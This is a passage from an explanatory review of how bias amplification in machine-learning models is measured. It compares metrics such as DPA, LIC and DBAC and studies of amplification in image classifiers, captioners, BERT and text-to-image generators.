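One example uses COMPAS, a dataset about people who have been arrested, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. Among white people, the share with no new arrest fell from 58.4% in the data to 55.4% in the model's predictions. Among African-Americans, the share with a new arrest fell from 55.8% to 51.3%. Both changes weakened the association between race and rearrest. The 2021 directional measure gave −0.038 for attribute-to-task amplification, but the multi-attribute version gave +0.038.

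Dora Zhao and colleagues had already argued that a negative score is not necessarily good. Women make up 52% of the people typing in imSitu, so negative amplification means the model shows fewer women typing, which could contribute to their erasure. For baking, where women are 60%, positive amplification would strengthen a stereotype. The worse direction depends on the label and the group, so they recommended reporting both raw and absolute scores.

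Their results show why both scores are needed. When they balanced COCO by duplicating images, the raw multi-attribute score was −16.3 and the absolute score was 21.9. These figures imply that rises in bias contributed 2.8 to the absolute score and falls contributed 19.1, so about 87% of the measured change was towards an even split or past it. Calling the whole 21.9 "amplification" would be misleading, but the raw score alone would hide the smaller rises.

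### Directional Predictability Amplification

Tokas and colleagues proposed Directional Predictability Amplification, or DPA, to combine the advantages of leakage with separate scores for each direction. It also uses attackers, but keeps the attacker's input fixed. For attribute-to-task amplification, one attacker predicts the true task labels from a person's true gender, and another predicts the model's task labels from the same information. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are the two attackers' performance scores, then:

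DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) ÷ (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

For task-to-attribute amplification, the attackers use the true task labels to predict the true gender and the model's predicted gender. As with leakage, the researchers add random errors to the true labels to match the model's accuracy. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the model reduced bias.

Dividing by the sum makes the same increase count for more when the original bias was small. If performance rises from 0.90 to 0.95, DPA is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03. If it rises from 0 to 0.05, DPA is 1, the maximum. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage, because introducing bias into unbiased data is more worrying than adding a little to data that is already biased. But any increase from zero, however small, gives a DPA of 1.

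They tested DPA on an image-recognition network called ViT, using a version of Angelina Wang and Russakovsky's masking experiment. The balanced COCO data contained 12 types of object and equal numbers of men and women with each. The network's task-to-attribute scores were:

| Measure | Original | Partial mask | Person masked | Surrounding box masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.0230 | 0.0280 | 0.0380 | 0.1039 |
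| 2021 directional measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directional multi-attribute measure | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0038 | 0.0043 |

A separate analysis of which pixels influenced the predictions confirmed that the network relied more on the background as masking increased. The background's contribution rose from 45.7% to 49.3%. In one example, the network focused on skis and ski poles, which had no labels in this set.

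The test supports the claim that DPA can detect bias that balanced labels hide. It is weaker evidence that DPA is better than the multi-attribute measure, which also rose at every step. Tokas and colleagues rejected that measure because it cannot detect a reduction in bias, but this experiment involved only increases.

DPA also has limitations. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a company hires 25% of each group. This dataset is unbiased under the directional measure but biased under DPA, because an attacker that always guesses "rejected" is right 75% of the time without using gender. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for such cases. DPA also gives only one total for each direction, so an increase in bias for cooking can cancel a reduction for gardening.

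### Image captions

*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) adapted leakage to captions in a measure called LIC. The method replaces gendered words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker, then trains a classifier to predict gender from the rest of the caption. LIC compares how well the classifier does on computer-generated captions with how well it does on human ones, and correct predictions count for more when the classifier is more confident.

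All nine captioning models tested in the main experiment amplified gender bias, and the Equalizer had the highest LIC score. Compared with a similar model without its correction for gendered words, the Equalizer reduced the gender error score from 12.9 to 7.7 but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. This supports the concern that the Equalizer adds stereotyped details when it gets a person's gender right.

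LIC scores depend heavily on the text encoder, the component that turns a caption into numbers for the classifier. One captioning model, NIC, scored 3.7, −0.8 and 1.9 with three different encoders, so the choice of encoder determined whether it appeared to amplify bias or reduce it. Hirota and colleagues called LIC robust because NIC always had the lowest score and the Equalizer the highest, which is a reason to trust those two rankings. The attacker also affects leakage for ordinary labels, but less. When Tianlu Wang and colleagues varied its design and the amount of training data, model leakage on COCO ranged from 68.5% to 71.0%.

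Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, proposed a directional alternative called DBAC. It hides gender words to measure attribute-to-task amplification and object words to measure task-to-attribute amplification, then divides the difference by the sum, as DPA does. Relative to their size, its gender scores varied on average 84.5% less than LIC's across six encoders trained from scratch, and 69.9% less across four pre-trained encoders. This consistency does not show that the scores are correct. The attribute-to-task calculation assumes that the object is the only relevant word left in a caption, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that other words could distort the result.

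Nair and colleagues also changed how the measure handles words that people use but the captioning model does not. LIC replaces all of these words with the same marker, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can become identical. This removes evidence of gender bias from the human captions and can make the model's captions seem more biased by comparison. DBAC instead replaces each word with the closest one in the model's vocabulary. When they made the same change to LIC, the measured bias in human captions rose by 4.3% or 6.4% on average, depending on how they chose the substitute words.

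## When models amplify bias, and compared with what

A model can amplify bias by making the most accurate guess. Suppose a set of cooking photographs gives no clue to the cooks' gender, and 66% of the cooks in the training data are women. Guessing "woman" every time is right for 66% of the photographs. Guessing "woman" for a random 66% of them would match the training ratio, but it would be right only 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will therefore learn to guess "woman" for 100% of the photographs, even though only 66% of the cooks in the training data are women.

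Most photographs contain some clue to gender, so the effect is usually smaller. A model that recognised gender in half of the photographs and guessed "woman" in the rest would predict women in 83% of all the photographs. The 2017 model predicted women in 84% of cooking images, but this does not prove that guessing was the cause.

### Avoidable and unavoidable amplification

Leino, Black and colleagues (*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, 2018) worked out how large this effect should be for a classifier with two classes. They defined bias amplification as the share of examples the classifier assigns to a class minus the share that actually belong to it. This definition doesn't involve protected groups, but it fits the cooking example if the two classes are "man" and "woman".

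They assumed that each class's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let *p* be the larger class's share of the examples, and *D* the distance between the averages of the two classes, in units of that spread. The most accurate possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, over-predicts the larger class by:

B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ D

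Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If women are 66% of cooks, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between men's and women's features (D) | Women's share of predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.25 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.34 |

The formula also works fairly well on some real data. In a diabetes dataset, 66% of examples belonged to the larger class and *D* was 1.15. The formula gives 0.09 for these values, and Leino and colleagues measured 0.08.

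Removing this kind of amplification makes an optimal classifier less accurate, unless it gets better features. The same effect may help explain why the 2017 COCO model predicted "man" for more images than actually showed one.

Other amplification is avoidable. Leino and colleagues created data with two equally common classes, for which the optimal classifier has no bias. They included many slightly informative features, most of which pointed to the same class. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step, relied too much on these features and over-predicted that class. The effect shrank with more training data. In a neural network trained to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity "attractive", removing selected features eliminated 95% of the prediction bias without reducing accuracy.

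In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied a different quantity. They compared a single model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each group. They say bias is amplified when the gap in test error between the groups is larger for the single model than for the separate models. They proved formulas for these errors in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and in a simplified neural network.

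Their main finding is that a joint model can widen the gap in error between groups even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlations. The outcome depends on model size, penalty strength and training length. In one set of experiments, longer training generally increased amplification in models with more parameters than training examples, but reduced the gap in smaller models. Because these results concern differences in error, they do not show that a model would turn an even gender ratio into an uneven one.

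### A controlled experiment

The causes of amplification are hard to isolate in real photographs because gender is related to clothing, setting and many other features. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) instead created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images. They used small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST and small photographs from the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. They randomly divided each dataset's categories into a positive and a negative class, and trained networks to predict the class.

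The researchers controlled the bias with a setting called ε, inverting positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to class, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the class completely. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of positive images and 80% of negative ones, so 80% of the normal images were positive. A model that predicted "positive" for 90% of normal images and 10% of inverted ones would then have an amplification score of 0.1.

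Hall and colleagues used the attribute-to-task score from the directional measure and repeated the experiment 20 times. They found no amplification at ε = 0, where there was no bias. At intermediate values of ε, the models consistently amplified the bias, and amplification generally increased with ε until the bias was close to its maximum. Amplification peaked at a lower ε on CIFAR-100 than on Fashion MNIST.

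At ε = 1/2, the link was already complete, so a model's mistakes could only weaken it. Amplification returned to zero on Fashion MNIST and became negative on CIFAR-100. In preliminary tests, a network correctly recognised whether an image was inverted for every Fashion MNIST image but only 96% of CIFAR-100 images, which probably explains the difference.

### Model size, data and training time

Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 models, meaning how complex a pattern the models could learn. They changed the number of layers, their width and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side.

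They suggested different explanations for the two increases. A small model cannot learn the complicated features that distinguish the classes, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to detect. A large model can learn both kinds of feature, and uses inversion to become more confident in its predictions. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

The most accurate models did not always amplify bias the least. A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the highest accuracy, but 0.00052 gave the lowest amplification. Accuracy also kept rising as the models became deeper and wider, even where amplification was increasing. Developers could check amplification as well as accuracy when choosing a model.

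Amplification also depended on the amount of training data, and was lower with very small or very large training sets than with those in between. More data helped the models learn the classes accurately. With very little data, they may have memorised accidental patterns and failed to learn the bias, so a low score did not mean that a model was good.

Amplification also changed during training. With ε = 0.3, it was highest early on, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. The models quickly became accurate on images that followed the bias, such as normal positive images, but took much longer to learn the exceptions. Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model design if they stopped training at different times.

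### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

The early amplification suggested that the models were learning inversion first because it was easier to recognise than the class. To test this, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the models predicted whether an image was inverted and the object in it determined the group. This time, the models reduced the bias early in training, but the reduction largely disappeared later.

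A second test varied the difficulty directly. The researchers blended pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories. One photograph showed the class that the model had to predict, and the other showed the group. For example, a faint bird could indicate the group in a picture whose class was "airplane". A setting called η controlled the blend:

blended image = η × group image + (1 − η) × class image

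When η was low, the class was easy to see and the models reduced the bias. Once η passed 0.5, the group was easier to see than the class and the score rose steadily, becoming positive at higher values of η. Because the bias in the data could stay the same throughout, this is the strongest evidence in the study that relative difficulty affects amplification.

Two extreme cases show why. Suppose 80% of the images in one group are positive. If the model can detect only the group, its most accurate guess is "positive" for every image in it, so 80% becomes 100%, as in the cooking example. If the model can detect only the class, its mistakes don't depend on the group. With 90% accuracy in each class, it would predict "positive" for 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the group, which weakens the bias.

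Dora Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern in real photographs, using COCO images in which people appeared at different sizes. Attribute-to-task amplification increased with the size of the box around the person, with a correlation of 0.89, or 0.94 for the version of the measure that includes combinations of labels. When a person takes up more of the image, the model usually has clearer evidence of their gender, which can then influence which objects it predicts.

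Photographs with larger people may also differ in other ways, such as the objects they contain, and a correlation cannot separate these effects. But the earlier masking experiment supports the same conclusion, since hiding people reduced attribute-to-task amplification. The effect was small overall. The average absolute change in the attribute-to-task direction was 0.003 on balanced COCO data and 0.011 on CelebA, where people fill more of the image, although the groups in CelebA were hair colours.

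Hall and colleagues studied only two artificial groups and tasks with two classes. Inversion changes the whole image uniformly, whereas signs of gender are varied and often ambiguous. Their results therefore show conditions that can cause amplification, but cannot be used to predict how much a particular model will amplify gender bias. Developers also have limited control over how easy a group is to recognise, and measuring this ease may require the kind of gender classifier they want to avoid.

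### Choosing a baseline

Amplification is the difference between the bias in a model's predictions and a baseline, so it depends on the choice of baseline as well as the model. Training labels are a natural baseline in image recognition, where each photograph usually has a correct answer, but less so in the many tasks that have no single correct answer.

Angelina Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with FitBERT, a tool that uses the language model BERT to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences of the form "she was a good cook", with either the pronoun or the occupation missing. They used 20 templates and 32 occupations, then compared the model's probabilities with four sets of reference statistics:

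| Reference statistics | Task-to-attribute | Attribute-to-task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Word counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | −0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

Here, the task is the occupation and the attribute is the pronoun. The model appeared to amplify bias strongly compared with an even split, slightly compared with Wikipedia, and not at all compared with the US workforce. All three comparisons used the same model outputs for "he" and "she".

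Only the Wikipedia figures describe text that BERT learned from, so they come closest to the usual definition of bias amplification. But they are rough because the researchers counted gendered words near occupations. For example, "She went to see the doctor" would link "doctor" with women even though the sentence does not give the doctor's gender. The negative score against labour statistics is an average. FitBERT favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the bias for some occupations and weakened it for others.

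A low score does not prove that a model is fair, even with a suitable baseline. Wang and Russakovsky examined the COMPAS system's predictions of rearrest and found that amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every decision threshold. But the false positive rate, the share of people who were not rearrested whom the system had classified as high risk, differed greatly between the groups at all realistic thresholds.

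A system can have zero bias amplification and still wrongly label people in one group as high risk more often than people in another. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group are arrested again, compared with 20 of 100 in a second group. A system labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, so it reproduces the difference exactly and has zero amplification. If 60% of the high-risk labels in each group are correct, the system wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested again (40%), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10%).

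Arrest records reflect past policing as well as crime, so training data drawn from them may be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky therefore argued that matching such data should not be the goal. They considered their measure more suitable for tasks with reliable labels, such as detecting automated social media accounts without disadvantaging people from particular regions.

### Image generators and their training data

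Text-to-image models raise a further problem because the captions on training images are worded differently from the prompts people write. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar studied this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), using Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public. They generated 500 images for each pairing of 62 occupations with four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Using an automatic classifier, they compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation.

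Their formula measures how much further the generated images are from an even split:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of training images of engineers and 10% of generated ones, so the amplification, measured by distance from 50%, was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. But captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of images showing women had captions with explicit gender words, compared with 30% of images showing men. The prompts contained no such words. When the researchers counted only training images of engineers whose captions had no gender words, women appeared in 10% of those too, and the amplification disappeared.

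They repeated the comparison for all occupations, making the captions and prompts progressively more alike:

| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
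| Random captions naming the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

Much of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. The model looks especially faithful at 0.68 because many of those captions stated the person's gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 better measures what the model does when the gender is unstated. Both figures remained significantly different from zero.

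The remaining 4.35 points with the standard prompts also varied with the wording, from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" a worker to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" one. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations from these averages if their bias changed direction between the training and generated images.

The original 12.57 points still reflect what users experience, because a short prompt produces a more skewed set of people than the training images for that occupation contain. The smaller figures show whether the model exaggerates the patterns it learned for similar descriptions.

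In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the link between data and models on a much larger scale. They used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions. For thousands of words describing people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often the images captioned with each word showed women. They then compared these figures with gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

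A straight-line fit to the data explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. It explained about 64% for Stable Diffusion and 57% to 71% for one CLIP model, depending on the test images. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger dataset, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have similar patterns.

This shows that bias in the data strongly predicts bias in the models, but not whether the bias grew. Suppose women's share of the training images is 10 points below half for one occupation and 20 points below for another. If a model doubled these gaps to 20 and 40 points, its gaps would correlate perfectly with those in the data. The same would be true if it halved them to 5 and 10. The slope of a line fitted to the gaps would distinguish the two cases, but the main results give only correlations and the share of variation explained.

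Even the slope would not show whether CLIP amplifies bias, because the researchers measured CLIP's bias by the similarity between words and images, but the data's bias as a percentage. For Stable Diffusion, both measures were percentages of women, so they could be compared directly. Girrbach and colleagues list amplification as one possible source of the variation that the line does not explain. But if a model exaggerated every bias by the same proportion, that amplification would be part of the variation that the line does explain.

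### Comparison with the workforce

Other studies compare generated images with the real world instead of the training data. Seshadri and colleagues point out that this tests how well the data and model together reflect reality. Suppose women are 16% of engineers but only 10% of the engineers in both the training images and the generated ones. The model adds no bias, but its images still under-represent women by six percentage points.

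Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, made this kind of comparison for Aymara, a company that sells AI evaluation tools. Contreras gave 13 commercial image generators 75 prompts about people at work and compared the results with US labour statistics:

| Type of occupation | Men in the workforce | Men in generated images | Difference (percentage points) |
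|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 |

Contreras concluded that the generators amplified occupational stereotypes. The figures support this for stereotypically male jobs but not for stereotypically female ones, where men appeared slightly more often than in the workforce. That difference was not statistically significant, and the paper's text describes it as an under-representation of men, which contradicts the paper's own averages.

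The generators over-represented men in all three categories, most of all in occupations without a strong stereotype. Much of the result may therefore reflect a general tendency to depict men, similar to the over-prediction of men that inflated the 2017 COCO score.

The averages also hide large differences between products. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of images for stereotypically male jobs and 4% for stereotypically female ones, so it exaggerated the workforce pattern in both directions. For Amazon's Nova Canvas, the figures were 64% and 37.5%, which is closer to an even split than the workforce is. Each percentage comes from only about 25 images. Without the training data, the comparison cannot show whether the differences came from the data, the models or other steps, such as automatically rewriting users' prompts.
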